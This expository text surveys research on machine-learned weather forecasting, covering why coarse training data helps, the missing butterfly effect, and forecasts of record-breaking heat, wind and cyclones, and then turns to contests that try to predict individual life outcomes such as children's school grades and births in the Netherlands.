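Forty years is a tiny record compared with the 10³⁰ years that van den Dool estimated it would take to find a good match between two weather maps. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses several explanations for the gap that can all be true.

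One explanation is that a network learns a smooth rule for how the atmosphere changes over one step, so it does not need an analogue for every state. For example, if doubling the pressure difference roughly doubles the wind, a few cases are enough to predict many others.

A network can also learn from similar events in other places. Even a jet stream of 180 km an hour carries air only about 1,100 km in six hours, so the weather at one point depends mainly on a region some 2,000 km across. About 125 such regions would cover the Earth, so the 57,000 states in Alet's training data contain about seven million regional examples. Consecutive examples are very similar, and a tropical region may reveal little about a polar one, but a network can still learn far more from these examples than from 57,000 unrelated maps of the globe. Hassanzadeh's team cites evidence that learned models apply what they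 learn in one region to another.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested a less obvious explanation themselves. They argue that learned models forecast well partly because their training data are coarse. ERA5 leaves out individual thunderstorms and gusts, and the models usually step forward several hours at a time. Forecast errors grow most quickly in these small, fast features.

### What happens when a network has complete data

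To test this idea, the researchers used a version of Lorenz's toy atmosphere with eight slow variables, which represent large-scale weather. Each interacts with 32 fast variables, which represent features such as thunderstorms. The slow variables follow the equation given earlier for the toy atmosphere, except that each one's rate of change is reduced by the sum of its 32 fast variables.

The team simulated this system for ten million steps and trained 12 networks of the same design. Some networks received only the slow variables and others received all 264. Their time steps were one, five or ten times as long as the simulation's own, or 36 minutes, three hours or six hours on the time scale of real weather. For every combination, one network learned to predict the next state and another the previous state. The two extreme cases gave these results for the slow variables:

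| Training data | Forecast error | Growth rate of tiny errors | Predicting the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow variables, six-hour steps | Lowest | About an eighth of the true rate | Works for a while |
| All variables, 36-minute steps | About seven times higher | Close to the true rate | Breaks down quickly |

The network with complete data forecast the real system much less accurately than the network with coarse data, although it behaved much more like that system. It had to predict every fast variable, and its small errors in these soon spread to the slow variables. The network with coarse data learned only the average effect of the fast variables. Similarly, an electricity company can forecast a city's total demand without predicting when each household will boil a kettle.

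Physics-based models usually benefit from more detail because they rely on hand-written approximate formulas for the effects of anything smaller than the grid, such as clouds. These formulas are a leading source of error, and a finer grid reduces the need for them. A learned model picks up the average effects from the data. The experiment shows that giving a network more complete data can make its forecasts worse. It does not show that incomplete knowledge is better than the true equations, because a simulation with those equations and an exact starting point would beat both networks.

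### Predicting yesterday's weather

Hassanzadeh's team also trained networks on ERA5 to predict earlier weather from later weather. They counted a prediction as useful while the correlation between the predicted and actual patterns of highs and lows stayed above 0.6. Forecasts were useful up to 9.1 days ahead, and predictions of the past up to 6.5 days back.

Any success in predicting the past is surprising, because friction and mixing erase small features of the flow, and a calculation that runs backwards has to restore them. If friction halves the speed of a small eddy every hour, then in reverse the speed doubles every hour, and so does any error in it. After a day the error is 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as large. When the researchers ran the equations of the toy atmosphere backwards, the calculation blew up almost immediately.

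The networks avoided this because their coarse data contained few of the features that friction erases fastest. The past was still harder to predict than the future, especially in the tropics, so the networks had learned something about the direction of time. Networks trained on the output of a simplified climate model gave similar results. That output contains no observations, so the results cannot be due to the way ERA5 mixes observations with a model.

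### The missing butterfly effect

In a physics-based weather model, a tiny disturbance grows by orders of magnitude within a day or two, starting at the smallest scales and spreading to larger ones. The smaller the disturbance, the faster it grows at first, which is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. In the models that Hassanzadeh's team trained on weather data, small disturbances grew at the same rate regardless of their size.

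The difference is large for very small errors. Lorenz estimated that errors in large-scale weather double in 2.4 days. If errors of every size doubled at that rate, making the starting error 1,000 times smaller would extend a forecast by ten doublings, or 24 days. In a model with the butterfly effect, the gain would be far smaller. Researchers who used a learned model to estimate how far ahead anyone could ever forecast might therefore greatly overestimate the limit. The difference matters less for everyday forecasts, because their starting errors are much larger, and learned and physics-based models respond similarly to errors of that size.

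Hassanzadeh and colleagues then looked for the effect in Pangu-Weather. They ran its four networks separately, so that each worked only from its own output. With the 24-hour network, small disturbances grew slowly, and forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. With shorter time steps, the growth of disturbances more closely matched that in a physics-based model, but the forecasts got worse. With the one-hour network, they were useful for only 2.0 days.

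Part of that loss may have a simpler cause, which is that errors had more chances to build up in the one-hour network's forecasts. That network takes 48 steps to forecast two days, while the 24-hour network takes only nine to forecast nine days. The one-hour network also produced too much small-scale variation and some unphysical behaviour near the poles. The toy atmosphere offers a better test. There, the networks without fast variables still mostly lacked the butterfly effect at the shortest steps, so a short step was not enough to produce it.

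The German weather service's model in McTaggart-Cowan's comparison fits the same pattern. It was trained in three-hour steps on a finer grid than the others, but not on longer forecasts. It kept more realistic detail than any other learned model, and its errors grew faster. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues attribute the faster growth to the lack of training on longer forecasts, so it is unclear from this model how much of the growth comes from finer data.

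### Combining learned models with physics

Weather services still need their physics-based models because learned models produce only some of the quantities that users need and occasionally predict impossible values, such as negative rainfall. Several services therefore use a learned model to guide a physics-based one. At every step, the combined system pulls the physics-based model's largest patterns (more than about 2,000 km across) towards the learned forecast, while the smaller patterns are calculated from the equations. The Canadian service uses a relaxation time of 12 hours, so the pull alone would reduce a gap between the two forecasts to 37% of its original size in that time.

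The Canadian and British hybrids in McTaggart-Cowan's comparison were about as accurate as ECMWF's physics-based model. Their temperature errors were 0.1 to 0.2°C larger than those of the learned models that guided them, apparently because the hybrids had restored small-scale variation. A hybrid may still be the better forecast for users who need realistic local winds or a full set of weather variables.

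NeuralGCM, a model from Google, calculates the large-scale flow from equations and uses a neural network for clouds and other small processes. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that it also lacks the butterfly effect, so adding physics to a coarse model does not automatically restore what the coarse data left out.

### Whether this is data-only forecasting

Descriptions of learned weather models often make them sound free of theory. Michigan Public (2025) contrasted models based on physics with Google's, which it said relied on history. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane center, said such models "look at historical records and tease out patterns and relationships".

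DeepMind's network contains no equations of air flow, but the historical weather data it learned from depends on them, because ECMWF used them to estimate the weather where nobody had measured it. In its present form, the network also needs a complete description of today's atmosphere to forecast tomorrow's, and that description also comes from ECMWF's physics-based system.

The developers also used meteorological knowledge to choose their data. ERA5 contains hundreds of variables, and they kept a few that meteorologists had long considered important.

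The physics in the reanalysis explains only part of the networks' success. If they had only learned to imitate ECMWF's model, they could hardly have become more accurate than it. They could do better because observations keep pulling the reanalysis back towards the real weather, so the change from one state to the next includes corrections to the model's mistakes, which a network can learn. A network can also learn the reanalysis's own faults. Most of the learned models in McTaggart-Cowan's comparison drifted towards temperatures that were too low, possibly because ERA5 differs systematically from the data used for the final stage of training. The German model, which was trained on a different reanalysis, did not drift.

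Learned weather models are strong evidence that a general-purpose method can forecast better than equations that experts have refined for decades. But the experts' work produced the training data, so the models' success does little to show that this work was unnecessary.

### Forecasting directly from observations

A model closer to forecasting from data alone would not use reanalysis. Aardvark Weather, presented in *Nature* in 2025 by a team led from the University of Cambridge, partly achieves this. It turns readings from satellites, weather stations, ships and balloons directly into a global forecast, without a physics-based estimate of the current weather, and it beat GFS on several variables. But its developers still used ERA5 in training as the reference for correct forecasts.

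ECMWF's experimental system GraphDOP learns only from observations and starts each forecast from them. It learns, for example, how the radiation that a satellite measures relates to the temperature that a balloon records, and how both change over time. This is much harder than learning from a reanalysis, because instruments measure different things at irregular places and times, and no observation gives the complete state of the atmosphere. In 2024 its developers reported skilful forecasts of some weather variables up to five days ahead. Models trained on reanalysis reach about nine days, although the two figures come from different tests.

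## Forecasts of record-breaking weather

A learned weather model can have small errors on average and still fail on the rare days that do the most damage. Those days are also the hardest test for a method that learns from the past. A forecaster who relies on analogues can never predict a temperature above the highest on record, because every forecast repeats something that has already happened. A neural network can output a higher value, but its training data contain no such values to correct its errors. The equations of air flow still apply when a record is broken. Forecasts of record heat are becoming more important, since hot records over land now fall several times as often as they would in a stable climate, according to *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026).

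### Training without the strongest cyclones

Climate scientists call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but absent from the record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created gray swans for a learned weather model, FourCastNet, by removing strong cyclones from its training data. They deleted every state in the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 millibars. This removed a quarter of the data, including almost all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest three of the five categories. They trained one version of the model on the remaining data. For comparison, they trained another on the complete data and a third on data missing a random quarter of the states, none of which contained a strong cyclone. They tested all the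 versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

The version trained without strong cyclones forecast ordinary weather, weak cyclones and even the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the other versions. But if the forecast began before a storm reached 988 millibars, the predicted pressure fell for about a day, then levelled off and barely dropped below 980, whereas Category 5 storms in ERA5 are below 970. If the forecast began after the storm had passed 988 millibars, the model predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours, it predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was unreliable. The version with a quarter of the data removed at random did well, so the smaller amount of data did not cause these errors.

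The remaining data still included many pressures below 988 millibars, from storms in the middle latitudes. These did not help, probably because such storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, so their low pressure occurs with different winds than in tropical cyclones. FourCastNet did benefit from strong cyclones in another ocean. When the team removed strong cyclones only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic, the model predicted that every Category 5 storm it was tested on in that region would strengthen, often to well below 970 millibars. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, it did about as well as the version trained on complete data.

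Because the team changed only the training data, this is strong evidence that FourCastNet could not extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones. The experiment covered one model and one kind of weather, although the team expects other learned models to behave similarly. It also showed that a model can forecast a storm's strength fairly well without representing its physics correctly. Within about 200 km of the storm's centre, even the version trained on complete data did not reproduce the balance between wind and pressure that real cyclones approximately follow.

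### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

*Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports that 144 mm of rain fell at Dubai Airport on 16 April 2024, about as much as in a normal year and a half. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), examines how two learned models handled the storm. In ERA5, a square of 100 by 100 km around the city received an average of 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for that area in the models' training data was 33 mm. Google's GraphCast nonetheless predicted 55 mm five days ahead and 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi, a Chinese model, predicted the right time and place five days ahead, but less than 33 mm of rain.

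GraphCast could have forecast the Dubai storm by extrapolating from weaker storms nearby or by learning from equally strong storms elsewhere, which the team calls translocation. Several findings favour translocation. Wind and humidity were each within the range previously seen around Dubai, and only their combination, which carried an exceptional amount of moisture north, was new there. The training data contained many storms of the same type between 20 and 50 degrees north, with as much rain or more. GraphCast's forecast for Dubai also depended on conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific, even over a single six-hour step, so it could have connected distant regions during training.

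This evidence is weaker than that from the cyclone experiment because GraphCast was not retrained without the similar storms, which would have taken too much computing. FuXi's forecast also shows that having similar storms in the training data does not guarantee a good forecast. GraphCast itself did poorly on the heaviest rainfall of this type. Its five-day forecasts for the five most extreme cases of 2020 to 2023, each with more than 90 mm in 12 hours, were far less accurate than for Dubai, although such amounts had fallen before somewhere in the world.

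ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai storm fairly well, so the case does not favour either approach. Learned models had a clearer advantage in southern China in August 2025. *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong, China* (2025) reports that they predicted the right order of magnitude of rain, while ECMWF's physics-based model forecast less than 100 mm a day near Hong Kong. Combining the two approaches can also work. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that, for the July 2023 floods in North China, a regional physics-based model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead when it took the surrounding weather from Pangu-Weather. When it used the US government's GFS model instead, it gave useful forecasts only up to three days ahead.

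### Records of heat, cold and wind worldwide

Researchers often choose single storms to study because the forecasts were strikingly good or bad. In April 2026, Zhongwei Zhang and three colleagues published the first global assessment of record-breaking weather, in *Science Advances*. According to a summary by Van Velthoven and colleagues, Zhang's team took local records of heat, cold and wind for 1979 to 2017 and looked at forecasts of later weather that broke them. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast did better. Zhang's team concluded that the design of learned models limits their ability to extrapolate.

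Several groups disputed this conclusion later in 2026. They mainly objected that each of the three learned models produces a single, smoothed forecast, which looks worse than it is when judged only on record days.

Suppose that the record for a certain day is 40°C, and that the best available information leaves three equally likely temperatures: 37, 39 and 41. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is their average, 39. Compare it with a forecast of 41 every time, and with one that picks 37, 39 or 41 at random, like a single run of a perfect physics-based model:

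| Forecast | Squared error on all days | Squared error on record days only |
|---|---|---|
| Always 39 | 2.67 | 4.00 |
| Always 41 | 6.67 | 0.00 |
| 37, 39 or 41 at random | 5.33 | 6.67 |

The forecast of 39 is right on average but 2 degrees too low on days that break the record. Judging forecasts only on those days makes the best forecast seem too mild and rewards a forecaster who predicts a record every day, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. If the range of possible temperatures were wider, the average would seem even milder compared with only the hottest outcomes. Errors that grow with the margin by which a record is broken therefore do not prove that a model cannot extrapolate.

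But this objection does not fully explain the results in the table. A single physically realistic run, picked at random, has a larger squared error on record days than the average of such runs. ECMWF's run had a smaller squared error than the learned models, so it must have tended towards extremes or contained information that the learned forecasts lacked. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that when heat records were broken, this run had been warmer than the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of cases, whereas a randomly chosen member would be warmer in about half.

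### Scores that count false alarms

A fair test has to include the days when a record could have fallen but did not. It also needs a proper score, meaning one that is best on average when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. The Brier score for a single event is

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. In the example, the true chance of a record is 1/3. A forecaster who reports 1/3 averages 0.22, one who always reports certainty averages 0.67, and one who always rules out a record averages 0.33.

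The Brier score ignores how far the temperature exceeds the record. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score takes this into account by adding up the Brier score for every threshold *z* above the record *r*:

score = ∫ (forecast chance of exceeding z − outcome for z)² dz, from z = r upwards

Suppose the forecast gives 37, 39 and 41 a chance of 1/3 each. If the temperature reaches 41, the score is (1/3 − 1)² over one degree, or 0.44. If it reaches 43, the score rises to 2.44 because the forecast had ruled out the last two degrees. If there is no record, the score is still 0.11 because the forecast gave a record a 1/3 chance. The forecaster has to set the record from earlier data and score every day, since choosing the days afterwards would bring back the dilemma.

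The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, applied several scores to the same single-value forecasts for 2022. Zhongwei Zhang, who had led the April study, was one of the four authors. On records that actually fell, ECMWF's physics-based run generally had the smallest errors, as in April. On a threshold-weighted version of the squared error, it was the worst of the four models at longer lead times. Their counts of hits and misses explain why:

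| Record | Model | Share of records missed | Share of forecast records that were false alarms | Forecast records per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | ECMWF, physics-based | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Heat | Aurora (Microsoft) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Wind | ECMWF, physics-based | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Wind | Aurora (Microsoft) | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

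ECMWF's run caught more records, but it also predicted 50% more heat records than occurred. The threshold-weighted squared error penalizes such false alarms heavily. If the record is 40°C, a forecast of 39°C is penalized 1 point when the temperature reaches 41°C, while a forecast of 41°C is penalized 3 points when it reaches only 39°C. City officials who worry more about missing a heatwave than about a false alarm might want the opposite weighting. Biegert's team found that the models were similarly good at telling likely records from unlikely ones, and that most of the difference in scores came from how readily they predicted extremes.

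An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), removed this difference by turning each forecast into probabilities based on what had followed similar forecasts. If 41°C has often followed a model's forecast of 38°C, a forecaster who knows this can treat 38°C as a warning. After this correction, GraphCast's forecasts for 2020 beat ECMWF's run for every type of record and at every lead time studied. But the team fitted the correction to the same cases it scored, so the result shows how useful the forecasts could be, not how well they would have worked at the time.

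### Learned ensembles and record heat

Ensembles avoid the problem of averaging because they contain many possible futures. Wessel and colleagues compared two from Google DeepMind, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble. They used forecasts for land areas in 2022 and counted a heat record whenever the temperature exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than ECMWF's, and GenCast's was 21% better. The learned ensembles also scored better at every other lead time, from 12 hours to five days.

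Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the heat records were hotter than all 50 of ECMWF's forecasts, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. In London on 19 July 2022, for example, the temperature was higher than in any of the forecasts ECMWF made 36 and 12 hours earlier, while the learned ensembles, especially GenCast, assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the actual value.

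A standard statistical correction based on forecasts from 2018 and 2019 closed part of the gap between ECMWF's ensemble and the learned ones. The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the learned ensembles, but it predicted too many, and its Brier score improved by only 14%. A simple bias therefore explains only part of the learned ensembles' advantage.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind over land in the same year, up to ten days ahead. They also measured how far each new record exceeded the old one, relative to the usual year-to-year variation in that month's extreme. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles' threshold-weighted scores for heat were 18% to 34% better than ECMWF's at the old record, and 55% to 62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. For cold, the advantage at the old record was 34% to 41%. All these advantages shrank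 in longer-range forecasts, and at ten days the advantage for heat at the old record was 2% to 10%.

The learned ensembles' growing lead on deep heat records is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it seems. Only 28 cases were that deep, and some may belong to the same heatwave. ECMWF's ensemble predicted such cases about eight times as often as they occurred, so the learned ensembles gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Even at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record fell. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it is a different skill from predicting the records that do fall. For deep cold records, the learned ensembles did better in the cases where a record fell, and WeatherNext 2's average penalty in those cases was about half of ECMWF's.

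### Which data count as the truth

The two studies of ensembles disagree about ECMWF's weakness. Wessel's team found that it predicted too few heat records, with about 1.5 actual records for each one predicted, while Van Velthoven's team found that it predicted far too many heat records broken by wide margins. The teams used different grids, looked at different margins, and used different estimates of the actual weather. Van Velthoven's team relied mainly on ERA5, and Wessel's on ECMWF's operational analyses, the estimates of current weather from which its high-resolution forecasts start.

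The choice between these estimates matters a great deal for extremes. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat over land and the operational analyses contained 795,818, but only 317,268 cases were in both. The choice also affects how the models rank. The final stage of training for WeatherNext 2 and GenCast used operational analyses. When Wessel's team scored the two models against ERA5, they lost most of their advantage on records, and ECMWF had the better Brier score at some lead times. Van Velthoven's team scored three ensembles trained only on ERA5 against operational analyses. These ensembles generally fell behind ECMWF at forecasting whether heat would pass the old record, though most regained the lead for records broken by a wider margin.

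Wessel's team therefore turned to measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records at these stations was 10% better than ECMWF's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours, and GenCast's was 7% and 16% better. Both learned ensembles still missed about half of the station records, while ECMWF missed 62% to 63%. The station data make it fairly certain that the learned ensembles forecast record heat better than ECMWF in 2022, but the size of their lead depends on the data used.

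A difference in reference data does not fully explain the April result either. Zhang's team mainly scored the learned models against ERA5 and ECMWF's physics-based forecast against ECMWF's own analyses, but the physics-based forecast was still more accurate when they scored all the models against those analyses.

### Wind and tropical cyclones

The evidence for wind is less favourable to learned models. In two-day forecasts, three of Van Velthoven's four ensembles were 16% to 19% better than ECMWF at the old wind record, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts, at two standard deviations beyond the record, two of the three successful ensembles were about 5% worse than ECMWF, and only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead throughout.

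The team also re-examined the single-value models from Zhang's study, using forecasts for 2020. For temperature, changing only the reference data could reverse the ranking. For wind, ECMWF's physics-based run had smaller errors on records that occurred, at every lead time and whichever reference the team used. A random physical run should not have this advantage over a good forecast of the average, so the learned models' weakness on strong winds is probably real. But on wind records that both a learned model and ECMWF had predicted, the learned models were closer to ERA5.

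In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in forecasts of tropical cyclones. For 41 storms in 2025, WeatherNext 2 gave the actual position a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did in about 90% of cases, and GenCast did in 78%. The learned ensembles also located the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately. But they underestimated peak winds, while ECMWF's average error stayed below 10%. Final training on operational analyses had not removed this bias. Most of their training used ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds even more.

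The learned models' storms were too weak, but stronger winds went with lower pressure almost as consistently as in the operational analyses, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84 compared with −0.88. The weak winds may therefore be easier to correct than a wrong storm structure would be, and DeepMind's separate hurricane model already largely avoids them. The test covered only cyclones that formed, so it did not count false alarms.

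### Local records and events without precedent

Forecasting a local record is a much easier test than forecasting an event unlike anything in the global data. A July temperature that has never occurred in Brussels may be normal in Seville, and a warm January day can break a monthly record with a temperature that is ordinary in April. The training data of a global model therefore probably include many comparable situations. Local records are also common. ERA5 has 622,799 record cases in 2022, nearly two for every grid cell on land. An atmospheric pattern can also be entirely new without breaking a record anywhere.

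Learned ensembles' success on record heat is compatible with FourCastNet's failure on Category 5 cyclones. Sun and colleagues removed every comparable storm in the tropics from FourCastNet's training data, whereas the ensembles' training archives included extremes from everywhere. Wessel's team acknowledges that its results do not rule out limits to extrapolation, and suggests more experiments in which researchers remove extremes from the training data and retrain the model.

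*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates rainstorms over south-east Texas. The researchers withheld the 96 most extreme stretches of storm, including Hurricane Harvey, and the model still produced storms beyond the most extreme ones in its training data. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall. However, the researchers instructed the model to generate extreme storms, so it did not have to predict whether one was coming. It also overestimated Harvey's rainfall over two catchments north of central Houston, where the median generated storm dropped 268 mm in 24 hours, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. Engineers can use such storms to test flood defences, but a forecaster also needs to know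 which of the many storms that begin similarly will become extreme.

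## Attempts to predict individual lives

Learned weather models compete with models built on equations, but there are no equations for how a person's life will go. Social scientists have theories about why some children do badly at school or why some couples have children, and records that follow thousands of people for years. Since 2017, researchers have run contests to test how well anyone can use such records to predict what will happen to a particular person.

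### Many teams, one data set

The contests follow a design called the common task method. An organiser chooses an outcome, gives every team the same data, and withholds the outcome for some of the people. Each team predicts the withheld outcomes using any technique it likes, and the organiser scores all the predictions with the same formula. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the design to the late 1980s, when DARPA, a US military research agency, adopted it to check whether the AI research it paid for was making progress. Withholding outcomes guards against overfitting, and if every team scores badly, one researcher's lack of skill cannot be the reason.

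Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) used this design for the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and eventually the children in five rounds between birth and age nine, which produced 12,942 variables on 4,242 families. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance (or "grit"), eviction, material hardship, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. They could train their models on the outcomes of half the families.

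Salganik's team scored the predictions by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error from predicting the training average for everyone)

A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, and one no better than predicting the average for everyone has an R² of 0. The best entries from the 160 teams reached 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and at most 0.06 for the other four outcomes. At 0.19, the typical error is still 90% as large as that from predicting the average grade for every child (√0.81 = 0.9).

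The organisers also tried a regression with four variables that an expert had picked. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The regression was only slightly less accurate than the best entries and more accurate than many of the others.

A useful forecast of a rare outcome can have a low R². Eviction affected only 6% of the families in the training data, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on measures of accuracy. Suppose a tenth of families face a 30% risk of eviction and the rest face a risk of 1 in 30, for an overall rate of 6%. A forecaster who knew every family's exact risk would have an R² of only 0.11, but could tell a charity which families were nine times as likely as the others to lose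 their homes. The best entry for eviction had an R² below 0.11.

For every outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the actual results. The size of an error depended mainly on the family and very little on the technique. Nearly every team predicted ordinary grades well and unusually high or low grades badly.

### Extending the test to 484 outcomes

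The six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from honours courses and breakfast habits to household income. They automatically combined two ways of scaling the data, ten ways of selecting up to 50 variables and 17 types of model, with different settings for each, to produce up to 15,160 models per outcome. To avoid overstating the accuracy of a model that did well by chance, they chose the best model using some families and measured its accuracy on others.

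The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The team compared each chosen model with a regression on the single variable most closely related to the outcome, and the median gain in R² was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was only 0.06.

A few outcomes were fairly predictable, including whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). The benchmark for height, a simple regression on the child's sex, reached only 0.33, but it matched the complex models' 0.62 when the researchers added the child's relative height at age nine. The complex models had therefore captured little more than the facts that boys are taller than girls at 15 and that tall children tend to stay tall.

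The results are provisional because Cantrell's team has so far used only 2,121 families, half the total, and is keeping the other half for a final check. The automated procedure could not tailor its methods to each outcome as a human team would. But it did about as well as the Challenge's winners on outcomes the Challenge had also covered, so automation probably does not explain the low scores.

### Predicting births in the Netherlands

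A few thousand families may be too few to learn from. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Dutch contest that tested this by offering teams both a small survey and records of the whole population. Teams had to predict whether residents aged 18 to 45 would have or adopt a child between 2021 and 2023, using information up to 2020.

In the first phase, 147 researchers in 41 teams used a long-running survey with more than 30,000 variables on health, work, relationships, values and other subjects. Most people in the relevant age group had left the survey by 2023, so the outcome was known for only 1,382 of them. In the second phase, 12 teams used government registers covering about 6 million people, with 4 million available for training. The registers recorded incomes, jobs, education, addresses and partners, as well as each person's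 relatives, neighbours and colleagues.

Accuracy in the ordinary sense would have been a poor score. Only 15% of people in the registers had a child, so a forecaster who predicted no births at all would have been right 85% of the time. The organisers used the F1 score, which combines two other measures. Precision is the share of people predicted to have a child who did have one. Recall is the share of people who had a child whom the model had picked out. Then

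F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Out of every 1,000 people in the registers, about 150 had a child. The best model picked out about 175 people and was right about 96 of them. Its precision was therefore 55%, its recall 64% and its F1 score 0.59. The table compares the winners with simple regressions:

| Forecast | Precision | Recall | F1 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers, basic demographics | 49% | 12% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
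| Registers, best model | 55% | 64% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Survey, basic demographics | 39% | 18% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Survey, stated intentions | 76% | 55% | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Survey, best model | 91% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.53 |

The F1 scores make the winners' lead over simple regressions on basic demographics look larger than it was. The regressions predicted a birth only when its estimated probability was above 50%, which is rare for an uncommon event. Several teams, including the winner on the register data, chose a threshold that maximized their F1 score. R² is calculated from the probabilities themselves, so the threshold does not affect it. By that measure, the best register model's lead was smaller but still large.

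The survey and register scores are not directly comparable, because F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common. In the survey data 22% of people had a child, compared with 15% in the registers. The survey rate was higher because people who reported a birth in 2021 and then left the survey counted as having had a child, while people who reported no birth and then left were excluded.

Sivak's team corrected for this by looking up the missing outcomes in the registers. The survey model's F1 score fell to 0.68 when they retrained it on the fuller data, and to 0.63 when they also removed parents from the test group until parents made up 15% of it. Most of the survey model's original lead over the register model has therefore gone, and the register model's score of 0.59 falls within the 95% interval for the survey model's new score (0.56 to 0.69).

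The researchers then tested both models on the same held-out people from the survey. The survey model was more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.09 compared with 0.12 for the register model, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The survey model had a slight advantage because it had trained on people from the same panel, but it had trained on fewer than 1,700 people, while the register model had trained on 4 million.

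### The value of asking people what they intend

Unlike the registers, the survey recorded whether people expected to have more children and how soon they hoped to have the next one. Sivak's team combined these answers into a single variable with nine categories, including one for couples who were already expecting a baby. A regression on this variable alone had an F1 score of 0.64, and only 38% of the survey entries beat it. Without any information on intentions, the best model's score dropped from 0.76 to 0.65. The score of another leading model, which used every variable from 2017 to 2020, dropped from 0.71 to 0.54, even though the model still had thousands of other answers to use.

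People who answer these questions are in effect forecasting their own lives, and they know things about their relationships and plans that no official record contains. Their forecasts still need some correction, because people who hoped for a child within three years had one much less often than those who hoped for one within one or two years. The regression learned this from the data and did slightly better than a rule that used each person's answer as the prediction.

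Adding cases improved the forecasts much less than these questions did. When the researchers trained the best register model on a sample about as small as the survey, its F1 score was 0.50. The score rose as they added people, but hardly improved beyond about 100,000. The survey model stopped improving at about 1,000 people. Each result describes a single model with a fixed list of variables, so a more flexible model might still make better use of millions of cases.

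In one experiment, adding the predictions of a model trained on the full registers to the survey model as an extra variable raised the survey model's F1 score from 0.63 to 0.68. Part of the gain came from variables missing from the survey and part from the number of cases. When the register model used only the variables that both sources shared, training it on 500,000 people did not help, but training it on about 4 million raised the score to 0.65. The test group contained only 395 people, of whom about 88 had a child, so a change of 0.02 depends on just a few people.

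### How much chance limits the forecast

Even if a forecaster knew everyone's intentions, some births would be impossible to predict. Suppose a couple wants a child and has a 5% chance of conceiving each month. For the birth to fall within three years, they have to conceive within about 27 months, and the probability that they don't is 0.95²⁷, or 25%. No amount of data on similar couples would show which ones won't conceive in time.

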